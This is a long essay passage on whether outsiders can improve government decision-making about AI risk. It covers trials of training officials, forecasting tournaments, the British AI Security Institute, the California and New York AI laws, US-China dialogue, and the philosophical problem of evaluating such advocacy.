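The blood donation result came entirely from officers who had heard from the blood bank that it needed their blood type. A general appeal made no significant difference. Mehmood and colleagues take this to mean that the trained officers considered whether their help would be useful. The researchers recorded promises and appointments to donate, but not how many people gave blood.

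It is odd that the combined lecture failed, since it contained the successful message and was equally long. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that people are kind partly to show what sort of person they are, and that kindness shows less about someone if character can easily change. Chance is another possible explanation. With 53 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least

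2.8 × √(2/53) ≈ 0.54 standard deviations

The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from the combined lecture. Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, although Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this one did so by only about 20%.

An earlier version, *Training Effective Altruism* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022), made a much bigger claim. It reported that a year after the training, officers were 50–100% more likely to choose social policies in their official work, and recommended more than four times as much additional funding for them. The effect appeared only among officers who had also received a book about empathy. This would be the most important result for anyone hoping to change what governments do, but the main text of the 2024 version leaves it out and follows the officers for only six months. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT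 Registry, the researchers were collecting data on all the officers' spending decisions by March 2023. They say others need to repeat the trial, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

The trial may not have changed anyone's aims in the sense that matters for AI. In the researchers' own model, how much an official helps others is

(v + w × y)/k, plus a term for wanting to look good

Here *v* is how much the official cares about helping, *y* is the outside reward for helping, *w* is how much the official values that reward, and *k* is how burdensome helping is. Mehmood and colleagues treat the successful lecture as raising *y*. It persuaded ambitious people that kindness is rewarded, which is useful as long as that is true. But an official deciding whether to halt a training run for the sake of foreigners may well expect to be punished for halting it. None of the tests set the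 interests of Pakistanis against those of anyone else.

### Getting officials to use evidence

Teaching officials to judge evidence may be easier than changing their aims. The same three researchers also trained Pakistani officials in econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to tell causes from coincidences. VoxDev's summary, *Training policymakers in econometrics* (2021), reports that the officials wanted causal evidence more after the training and responded more to it.

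The largest trial of this kind involved Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with a national association of municipalities. In the first, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then buy the results of a real study with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and did so more when the study was large, but about a quarter didn't change their estimates.

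The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several trials in which such letters had increased payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminders. About 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending them, and a mayor's attendance at the session raised the chance of this by 10 percentage points.

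That is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. If the invitation made no difference to those who stayed away, inviting 1,000 mayors would lead about 38 more municipalities to send letters. The mayors also had little reason to refuse, because reminder letters are cheap and simple and bring in money that a mayor can spend on anything. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked partly by drawing attention to tax collection, and that a recommendation without evidence might have done as well.

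Governments can even neglect evidence they helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials run in 30 US cities from 2015 to 2019. A national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people, had helped the cities run them. The researchers contacted the 67 city departments responsible and found that the cities had adopted one of the tested messages in only 27% of cases.

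The strength of the evidence barely predicted which messages cities adopted. Collins (2024) notes in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the messages that had appeared to make things worse, almost the same as the overall rate. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a letter or email the city was already sending. A city that has improved its usual letter will probably send the better version next year, while a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it.

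Inertia is a likelier explanation than the cost of new letters, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They also asked experts and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups expected evidence to matter more than it did.

For AI, this suggests making safety evidence part of something a government already does. If a defence ministry already inspects software before buying it, the inspection could include a test for dangerous behaviour. Officials could easily ignore a new report that none of them has to act on.

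### Forecasts that the agencies didn't use

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, held a forecasting tournament between teams based at universities. It asked several hundred questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date, and scored the answers by how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. In its simplest form, this Brier score is

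(p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave 60% scores 0.16, so a lower score is better.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. It recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them short training in probability, and grouped the best 2% of forecasters into teams. It then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. The last step helps because when forecasters each know only part of the evidence, their average tends to be too cautious. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped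 the other teams.

They also report that it beat professional analysts with access to classified information. But the comparison was between the project's best way of combining forecasts and the prices on a prediction market the analysts used. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, concluded that the method of combining forecasts explained part of the advantage, and that the volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both used markets.

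*Cause Area Guide* (2020), written for people who want to improve institutions, expresses the hope that practices like these could do a great deal of good if important institutions adopted them. American intelligence agencies mostly haven't, and they closed their internal prediction market in 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed national security professionals to find out why the agencies had not built such forecasts into their regular reports. The interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, decision-makers who had little interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. The idea did spread to Britain, where officials set up a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, but ministers don't necessarily act on its forecasts.

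This was a favourable case for outsiders, because the government paid for the research and the winning method clearly worked on the questions the government asked. But most of those questions had answers within about a year. Nobody can build a track record of forecasting whether an AI system will permanently escape human control, so officials who ignored good forecasts about elections would have a stronger excuse for ignoring forecasts about AI escape.

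### Changing whole states

Governments have tried to reform other governments on a much larger scale. Steven Finkel, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Mitchell Seligson studied the democracy programmes that the US aid agency, USAID, ran from 1990 to 2003, which paid for things like election monitoring, training for judges and support for civic groups. In 2007 they estimated that an extra $10 million in a year would produce about five times as much democratic progress as the average country would otherwise make. Ordinary yearly progress was tiny, so the gain would still be small, though cheap.

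The estimate may be too high, since donors tend to spend money where democracy already has a chance. Finkel and colleagues tried to correct for this, but donors did not assign the aid at random. A follow-up found that the aid did less good in countries to which the United States also gave a lot of military aid. Either the recipient government or the donor can also end the aid. Russia expelled USAID in 2012, and the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025.

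The European Union has had more influence because it offered a much larger reward, membership. In 1993 it decided that new members would need stable democratic institutions, the rule of law, protection for minorities, a working market economy and the ability to carry out EU law. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of the first group invited to negotiate because Vladimír Mečiar's government did not meet the democratic condition. This gave the opposition a powerful argument, but the change of government still depended on Slovak voters, who elected a coalition of Mečiar's opponents the next year. Slovakia joined in 2004.

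Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz tested the idea more broadly in 2008, using 36 countries near the EU between 1988 and 2004. The prospect of membership was strongly associated with democratic progress, after allowing for economic development and other influences. Where the EU offered less than membership, the association was weaker and less reliable.

The reward also stops working once a country has received it. Hungary joined the EU in 2004, and in 2022 the European Parliament declared it an "electoral autocracy". By then the EU could withhold money but not membership. Nobody can offer the United States or China a reward this large. For China, the closest equivalent might be access to the most advanced chips, but the United States restricts those chips to stay ahead, and selling them in exchange for political reform would give up that advantage.

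Reforms that a government accepts to earn a reward may change little in practice. Matt Andrews, who studies public management at Harvard, argues in *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development* (2013) that poor countries often copy the appearance of good institutions without making them work. They pass model laws and open new agencies because donors recognise these as progress, but officials carry on much as before. He and his colleagues call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that have evolved to look like dangerous ones. In Uganda, one of his examples, anti-corruption laws scored close to full marks in an international assessment, but enforcement scored far lower.

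In an earlier study of 31 African countries, Andrews found that governments had become better at preparing budgets and passing laws than at following them. Reforms also went further when they depended on a small group of officials, such as a budget office, than when they needed cooperation from people across government. His alternative is to start from a problem that local people want to solve, try something small, and adjust it as they learn.

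This matters for AI policy because a country can easily found an AI safety institute that looks like Britain's but has no access to unreleased models and no staff able to test them. A reformer should ask what the institute could do if a company refused to cooperate. Andrews mainly studied poor countries trying to satisfy foreign donors, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is in that position. But a government can also set up an impressive-looking institution to reassure its own voters or a treaty partner.

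### How outsiders got into British AI policy

Britain's AI institute is probably the best example of outsiders quickly giving a government new abilities. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning against a race to build "God-like AI". The same month, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. In June it made Hogarth the chair, reporting directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary.

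According to the taskforce's first progress report, the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when Hogarth arrived. He recruited others from universities and AI companies, and set up an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and senior national security officials. Sunak was about to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which gave everyone a deadline. He launched the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, at the summit in November 2023. The institute survived the change of government in 2024, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

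This was easier than most reforms because the prime minister wanted it, the money was already available, and founding a new body threatened few existing officials. It also depended on a small group of people, and Andrews found that such reforms go furthest. The outsiders gave one part of the British state the staff to find out what AI models could do, without having to persuade the whole state to value the future more.

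Outsiders greatly improved the government's ability to learn the facts, but its power to act on them changed much less. In June 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised to give the government early or priority access to their models, but no law required them to. Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. Three years after Bletchley, the institute still relied on the companies' agreement.

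### How the state laws passed

American campaigners sought binding rules and met stronger opposition. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of very expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group worried about extinction, was one of its sponsors, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

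The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models even though smaller ones could also be dangerous. He sought advice from experts including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

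Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The youth-led campaign group Encode co-sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it. Technology trade groups still opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules. The campaigners had dropped many of the demands that the companies disliked most, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

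New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The original text banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. By then a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced it would spend heavily to keep Bores out of Congress. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

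The laws show that outsiders can get governments to impose duties on AI companies, even against well-funded opposition, but they don't show how much credit any one campaign deserves. The companies were outsiders too, and they also did a lot to determine what passed, so opening a government to outside influence also gives more influence to people with more money and different aims.

The laws also cover what companies must disclose, and leave most of the hardest decisions to others. No state can negotiate with Beijing or decide how the US armed forces use AI. Opponents have also sought federal help to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

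### Access to Chinese decisions

Foreigners have far fewer ways to influence China. They cannot fund a campaign for a bill because China has no independent legislature to pass it, and a Chinese company that lost an argument with the government would be taking a risk if it funded the government's opponents. Since 2017, foreign charities and other non-profit groups have had to find a Chinese sponsor and register with the police to work there permanently. A randomised trial of empathy training for party officials is hard to imagine without the party's approval, and the party would presumably also decide the content of the lectures.

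Outsiders work mainly through unofficial dialogue, often called Track II diplomacy, in which scientists and former officials discuss what their governments cannot easily discuss themselves. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, American and Chinese scientists agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. Henry Kissinger discussed AI with Xi Jinping in 2023. The two governments then held official talks in Geneva, and agreed that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

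To find subjects for further talks, Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents from American and Chinese government bodies and companies. They read each one line by line in its original language, marked every passage that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI, and judged whether the two countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly. The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. For example, both sides wanted AI systems to be reliable and wanted users to know more about how the systems work.

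The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This was a sensible way to avoid diplomatic politeness, but official documents can still differ a lot from what governments do. The judgements were also partly subjective, and the researchers did not calculate how often coders agreed. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, so he has some interest in finding dialogue promising.

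Much of the American evidence also soon went out of date. The team gathered its documents in April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump rescinded one of the most important, an executive order by President Biden. A Chinese official who had spent months studying the American government's views on AI risk would have had to start again. The study usefully shows that the two governments had things to talk about, but it only compares their statements and doesn't test whether talking had changed any decision in Beijing.

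The nuclear agreement looks like the best example of outside influence, but Beijing might have agreed without any of the unofficial meetings. Kissinger and others had raised the issue beforehand, and the agreement protects both countries from an obvious danger. But Chinese generals had their own reasons to want humans in control of nuclear weapons. Agreeing was also easy, because there is no sign that either side had to give up a system it wanted to build.

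The Soviet Union is a somewhat more hopeful example. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who met Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere brought home arguments for limiting nuclear tests and missile defences. They had trouble reaching their leaders, but a leader they persuaded could act quickly because few people could block him. They had the most success under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already looking for new ideas. If China is similar, Western researchers should probably focus on helping Chinese scientists who are trusted at home, and expect little until a senior leader wants to listen.

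### Does reform still help whoever leads?

The claim is much weaker if outsiders can influence mostly open societies. In the earlier invented example, where A was the likelier leader, successful reform cut the total risk by 1.4 points if only A reformed and by 1.2 if only B did. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of success in A but only 3% in B, because B keeps them out. The expected reductions are then 0.42 and about 0.04 points. More than nine-tenths of the benefit depends on A leading, so anyone doing this work is in practice counting on A to lead, much like the people who want A to win.

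The reform can still be worth trying. It could increase the total risk by slowing A down, but in this example, A's chance of leading would have to fall from 70% to below about 58% for that to happen. Transparency rules like California's are unlikely to shrink the United States' lead that much, but a long halt that China didn't match might.

China could also benefit from reforms in the United States without reforming itself. If the US government let Chinese inspectors check American data centres, Beijing would have a reason to believe American promises. It might then accept the same inspections in return, without becoming more democratic or caring more about foreigners.

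## Can anyone tell whether the effort did good?

If a charity spends five years trying to improve how one government makes decisions about AI, its donors will want to know whether the money did any good. To find out, someone has to measure how the government changed, work out how much of the change the charity caused, and judge whether the change made a catastrophe less likely. A careful evaluator can usually do some of the measuring, but will struggle to assign credit and may never be able to check whether the risk fell.

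### What to measure

Several organisations already score governments. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains how the bank combines 35 sources, including expert assessments and surveys of households and firms, into separate scores for voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption.

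All six scores record perceptions. Jiang and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that corruption leaves few records and that surveys can reveal when courts work worse than they should under the law. Governments also find it harder to manipulate outside opinion than to adopt whatever policy an index counts. But ideology, expectations and recent events can influence what people say about their government.

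The score for government effectiveness comes closest to measuring decision quality, since it covers the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of a government's decisions. None of the six scores covers how much weight a government gives to foreigners or future generations. The score for regulatory quality reflects how well people think a government's rules promote private business, so it might even fall if a government halted a profitable AI training run for good reasons.

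The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, asks thousands of experts detailed questions about elections, courts, the media and civil society. Its scores are more useful for judging whether anyone could stop a government from misusing AI. One question, about how far political leaders justify important policies in terms of the common good, also comes close to measuring institutional values. But leaders can talk about the common good without pursuing it.

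The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, publishes an index that deals with AI itself. The group asks, for example, whether the public can take part in making a country's AI policy, whether an independent body oversees AI, and whether the country has endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It also asks whether governments put their principles into practice, which is much harder to judge than whether they endorsed them.

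| Index | What it mostly records | How a score might rise without making AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide Governance Indicators | Perceptions of how well institutions work | Companies find regulations easier to deal with |
| V-Dem | Experts' ratings of democratic institutions and practices | Leaders appeal to the common good more often |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | AI policies, commitments and oversight | The government endorses principles it rarely applies |

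A government's real aims show most clearly when it has to give something up to pursue them. An evaluator could record whether a regulator has ever used its strongest power, or how much money a ministry moved to safety testing from something it wanted more. This takes far more work than downloading an index, and the answers can still be ambiguous. For example, Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons protected many foreigners, but it also served the American national interest.

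When the World Bank changed its method in 2025, it recalculated every governance score back to 1996, so anyone comparing an old download with a new one could mistake the change of method for better government. Jiang and colleagues warn that their indicators are too coarse to show which policy caused a change. The pandemic showed that a good score may not predict conduct in a crisis.

### Who deserves the credit

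Reformers can easily count their visits to policymakers and the fact sheets they send, but *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012), an article about health campaigns, points out that these counts may reveal little about whether anyone's attitudes or actions changed.

Results are hard to interpret too, as the political scientist Steven Teles and his co-author Mark Schmitt explain in "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They compare two American campaigns. In one, supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over many years on research, media work and building coalitions. By 2007 they had set aside tens of millions for campaigns aimed at key legislators. Congress passed the reform in 2010.

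Campaigners against global warming spent more than a decade working for a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits. Their supporters included a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of environmental groups behind one plan, and large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the health campaign may have succeeded where this one failed mainly because of luck. The two campaigns used very similar methods, but an evaluator would probably have recommended those methods after studying only the health campaign and advised against them after studying only the climate campaign.

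Tactics also stop working once opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was effective until everyone did it. Early victories can be misleading too, because a modest law may satisfy politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust its supporters and stir up opposition. California's transparency law for AI companies might lead to stronger rules, or it might persuade legislators that they aren't needed.

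Whether an effort looks successful can depend on when the evaluator looks. Airline deregulation lasted, but the American tax reform of 1986, which had seemed a historic success, was undone over the following years. The campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment failed to change the US Constitution, though Teles and Schmitt say the courts later delivered much of what its supporters wanted.

Even when a campaign helps, the result may not show it. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 52%. The bill is then only 1.04 times as likely to pass as it would have been without the campaign. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the campaign had this effect, rather than none, should end up about 51% confident if the bill passes and about 49% confident if it fails. To detect a two-point difference reliably, researchers would need roughly 9,800 similar bills with campaigns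 and another 9,800 without them.

The campaign may still be an excellent use of money. If it costs $2 million and the law would be worth $1 billion to the public, raising the law's chance of passing by two percentage points is worth $20 million on average. Donors who insist on seeing the effect would refuse to fund the campaign.

Dividing credit among several groups is a separate problem. Suppose a law passes because one group's research persuaded the governor and another group's campaign persuaded the legislature. If the law needed both efforts, each group can say that it would not exist without them. If either effort would have been enough alone, removing one group would have changed nothing, so neither seems to deserve credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each group half the credit in both cases. But to calculate it, an evaluator has to know what would have happened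 under every combination of efforts, and can observe only the one that occurred.

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to support many efforts and judge them as a group over a long period. They also recommend assessing advocates instead of single campaigns, by asking which organisations adapt well and which are trusted by others in the field. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who pieces together accounts from sources she knows to be biased.

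In *how to evaluate advocacy*, Levine notes that their paper contains little data, though he admires the experience behind it. Professional evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field has more to offer than randomised trials. They help clients write down their assumptions about how change will happen, so that everyone can later see which were wrong.

The advice to judge a whole portfolio works less well for AI than for most causes. A funder who backs campaigns for 50 different laws can count how many passed, but one who backs 50 ways of preventing the same AI catastrophe will see only one final outcome for all 50. Assessing the advocates has a different weakness, since an adviser's influence with officials doesn't show that the advice makes anyone safer.

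### Effects that could go either way

An official who learns how powerful AI may become could decide to slow companies down, or that the country must build powerful AI before its rival does. The same government may do some of each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a briefing has a 2% chance of changing an important decision. The changed decision could lower the risk of catastrophe by up to 1 percentage point if it leads to caution, or raise it by up to 2 points if it leads to racing. On average, the briefing would then change the risk by somewhere between a 0.02-point decrease (1 in 5,000) and a 0.04-point increase (1 in 2,500). If only the two extremes are possible, the briefing lowers the risk on average only when caution is more than twice as likely as racing.

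A more careful message might improve these odds. Officials who hear how a particular kind of system escaped its operators' control probably have less reason to race than officials who hear that AI will decide the next war. But the person giving the briefing cannot control who repeats it or which part a president remembers.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) faced this problem as a funder. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser wrote that it was hard to find any intermediate goal that would clearly improve the outcome if achieved. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by increasing economic growth, but it would leave less time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty".

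His arithmetic shows why the risk of harm matters even to a funder who expects most grants to fail. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing produces 40 units on average. If 20 of those 60 percentage points are instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units, although a large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm. A funder who requires at least 30 units per million dollars should therefore make the first grant and refuse the second.

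Muehlhauser reported that he was unsure whether an action would do good or harm more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research. Open Philanthropy's grants therefore went largely to research on how AI might develop and which goals would help. They also paid for training people, advising governments and companies, and pursuing a few goals he had come to think were beneficial, such as better methods for making sure advanced AI systems are reliable.

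This was a sensible response, but it only postponed some of the uncertainty. Someone trained on a scholarship might later advise a government to sign a treaty or to race to build advanced AI. Muehlhauser acknowledged that even the work he thought had helped had probably helped only slightly, and that some doubt usually remained about whether it had done good or harm.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned a survey of other people in the field. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 answered. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they had for managing AI, how large they thought the existential risk was, and when they expected transformative AI. Rethink Priorities shares the summary of results only on request.

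The survey is now mainly of historical interest. One of the people who ran it later wrote that it came before ChatGPT and other events that opened new opportunities for policy, so Rethink Priorities expected readers to notice some odd omissions. The survey's respondents were also chosen for their knowledge of longtermist AI governance, which is AI policy work motivated by concern for the very long run. If most of them had agreed that a goal was good, that would have been useful to a funder, but they might all have read the same arguments and made the same mistake.

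### A test that happens only once

Most safety work improves through repetition. An airline can compare years with and without a new procedure, but an existential catastrophe happens at most once. In the earlier invented example, improving both governments cut the total risk from 13% to 10.4%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore rose from 87% to 89.6%, so survival would be very weak evidence that the reform had worked. A catastrophe would be only modest evidence that it had failed, and might leave nobody to evaluate it.

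Aviation investigators also learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Governments could track minor AI incidents in the same way. But better reporting raises the count, as it did with COVID-19 infections, and nobody knows how closely the number of minor incidents follows the chance of a very large incident. Better officials might prevent hundreds of small failures and still make the wrong decision in the most important emergency.

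Some philosophers think the difficulty is much more fundamental than a shortage of data. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves begins by observing that even trivial actions have enormous later effects. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. The delay can change which children they conceive, and everything those children go on to do.

These effects don't fade, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If each of *n* independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the average distance of the total from zero grows in proportion to √*n*. After a million such effects, that distance would be about 800 units. So nobody can be confident that helping the old lady will turn out best.

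Greaves thinks this "simple" kind of cluelessness is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might leaving her alone, and we have no more reason to expect it from one choice than from the other. On average these unknown effects cancel out, so we can decide based on the effects we can foresee.

The "complex" kind worries her more. It arises when there are reasons to expect systematically better results from one action, other reasons to expect them from the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. She also mentions Emily Clough's concern that when foreigners pay for health services, citizens may demand less from their own governments.

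Attempts to improve AI policy fit this description. A strict safety law might prevent an accident, or it might help a less careful country catch up. The arguments for these two effects rest on different evidence about companies, regulators and rivals, so an evaluator cannot assume that the effects cancel out. Karnofsky raises a more modest version of the same worry when he doubts that anyone can predict the long-run effects of a new voting system.

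Greaves allows that the right answer may simply be to make a best estimate of each probability and choose the action with the best average result. But she also explores the idea that weak evidence should leave someone with a range of probabilities.

Suppose the briefing changes an official's decision, and the evaluator can say only that the chance of caution rather than racing is between 50% and 80%. At 50%, the briefing raises total risk by 0.01 percentage points on average. At 80%, it lowers it by 0.008 points. One rule Greaves considers forbids an action only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so the charity may give the briefing or withhold it. A stricter rule forbids an action if an alternative is better at even one probability in the range, so it would forbid both giving the briefing and withholding it.

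### Whether anyone can compare the total effects

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) takes this line of thought further in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, which summarises a longer series he wrote. He argues that preferring one action on impartial altruistic grounds requires some reason to expect its consequences to be better overall. He thinks people understand the consequences of every action too coarsely to have such a reason, so he concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another.

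He doesn't extend this to everyday aims, because people understand how ordinary things work and have a long record of getting ordinary decisions right. He argues that they have neither advantage when they try to influence the development of superintelligence or the civilisation that follows. Effective altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good, which suggests that more remain undiscovered. Early warnings about the dangers of AI are a plausible example, because they may have encouraged some people to found companies that build it.

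One reply is that intuitions only have to be slightly better than chance. Good forecasters do beat chance on political events, even when they cannot list everything that might affect the result. DiGiovanni answers that their record comes from systems people understand fairly well, and that intuitions about the distant future may be biased by which possibilities happen to come to mind. Others argue that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average. He objects that we can't conclude they balance just because we don't know which are larger.

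Some philosophers think certain actions are so clearly better for the world than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has better total consequences, because those consequences depend on an extremely complicated set of effects. This is a fair point about the whole future, but many people will still be more confident that preventing a nuclear war is good than that all of his premises are true.

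In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of his argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize with an essay arguing that some options can be ruled out even when probabilities are very imprecise.

A small invented case shows the idea. Suppose there are two plausible ways of estimating the future, and a charity has four options.

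| Option | Benefit on the first estimate | Benefit on the second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a strict law | +10 | −8 |
| Campaign against the law | −8 | +10 |
| Campaign weakly for a vague law | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | +1 | +1 |

Tossing the coin is better than the weak campaign on both estimates, so the charity has a reason to reject the weak campaign. Thornley then suggests choosing an option that is the single best on at least one estimate, which here means campaigning for or against the strict law. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, admired the argument but thought it gave little support to the remaining options, since an option can be best on one estimate and terrible on another.

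Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, suggested that preferences could come in degrees. One formula he gave as an example divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. For the briefing, the possible effects run from 0.01 points of extra risk to 0.008 points of reduced risk. The midpoint is a loss of 0.001, and half the width is 0.009. Compared with doing nothing, the briefing therefore scores about −0.11, which is a slight reason against giving it. A score of −1 would mean that it never did better than doing nothing. Clifton's main concern was that nobody can say precisely where such ranges begin and end, and here a small change at either end would be enough to reverse the result.

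The judges said these essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is weak evidence for DiGiovanni's conclusion, because he was one of the three judges. Aldred and Tremlett report that much progress remains to be made on the problem.

Even if he is right, he has not shown that improving governments does harm, because his argument applies equally to leaving them alone. He also accepts that values such as honesty and compassion can guide people. Someone could want officials to know the truth about AI because citizens deserve an informed government, without claiming to know what will happen over the next thousand years. His argument is a much stronger objection to Karnofsky's phrase "robustly good", if that means good for the whole future on any reasonable view.

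### What an evaluator can still find out

An evaluator can learn a lot by asking smaller questions. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) argues that people can evaluate both the process and the results of advocacy well enough to learn from it and hold advocates to account. Its example is a programme in Tanzania that helped businesses press for better policies. The same approach will reveal less about AI, where success depends on preventing a single disaster that nobody has ever seen.

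One useful method is process tracing, which uses drafts, minutes, emails and interviews to reconstruct how a decision was made. The evaluator looks for evidence that would be likely if the reformers had mattered and unlikely if they had not. Suppose an unusual paragraph from a charity's proposal appears word for word in a law. This is much stronger evidence of the charity's influence than the fact that the law passed. If there was a 30% chance of this match when the charity had influence and a 1% chance when it had none, an evaluator who started with even odds should become about 97% confident that it had influence.

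Muehlhauser's favourite example shows the strength and limits of this method. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the spread of weapons. Ash Carter and others wrote its report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a bill that Carter helped draft, and the resulting programme had helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

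Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. Few charities can trace a law so clearly to a grant. But by Carter's own account, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The foundations clearly contributed, and may have improved the law or sped it up. The documents cannot show how many warheads would have remained without the foundations' help.

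Funders can also record forecasts before they spend the money, such as the chance that an agency will gain a new power within two years with and without their help. If a funder gives each of 100 separate projects a 20% chance of success, about 20 should succeed. Fewer than 12 or more than 28 successes would suggest that the funder misjudges projects, since chance alone would seldom produce such a result. Written forecasts also stop people from claiming after a victory that they always expected it. However, once the grant is made, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened without it.

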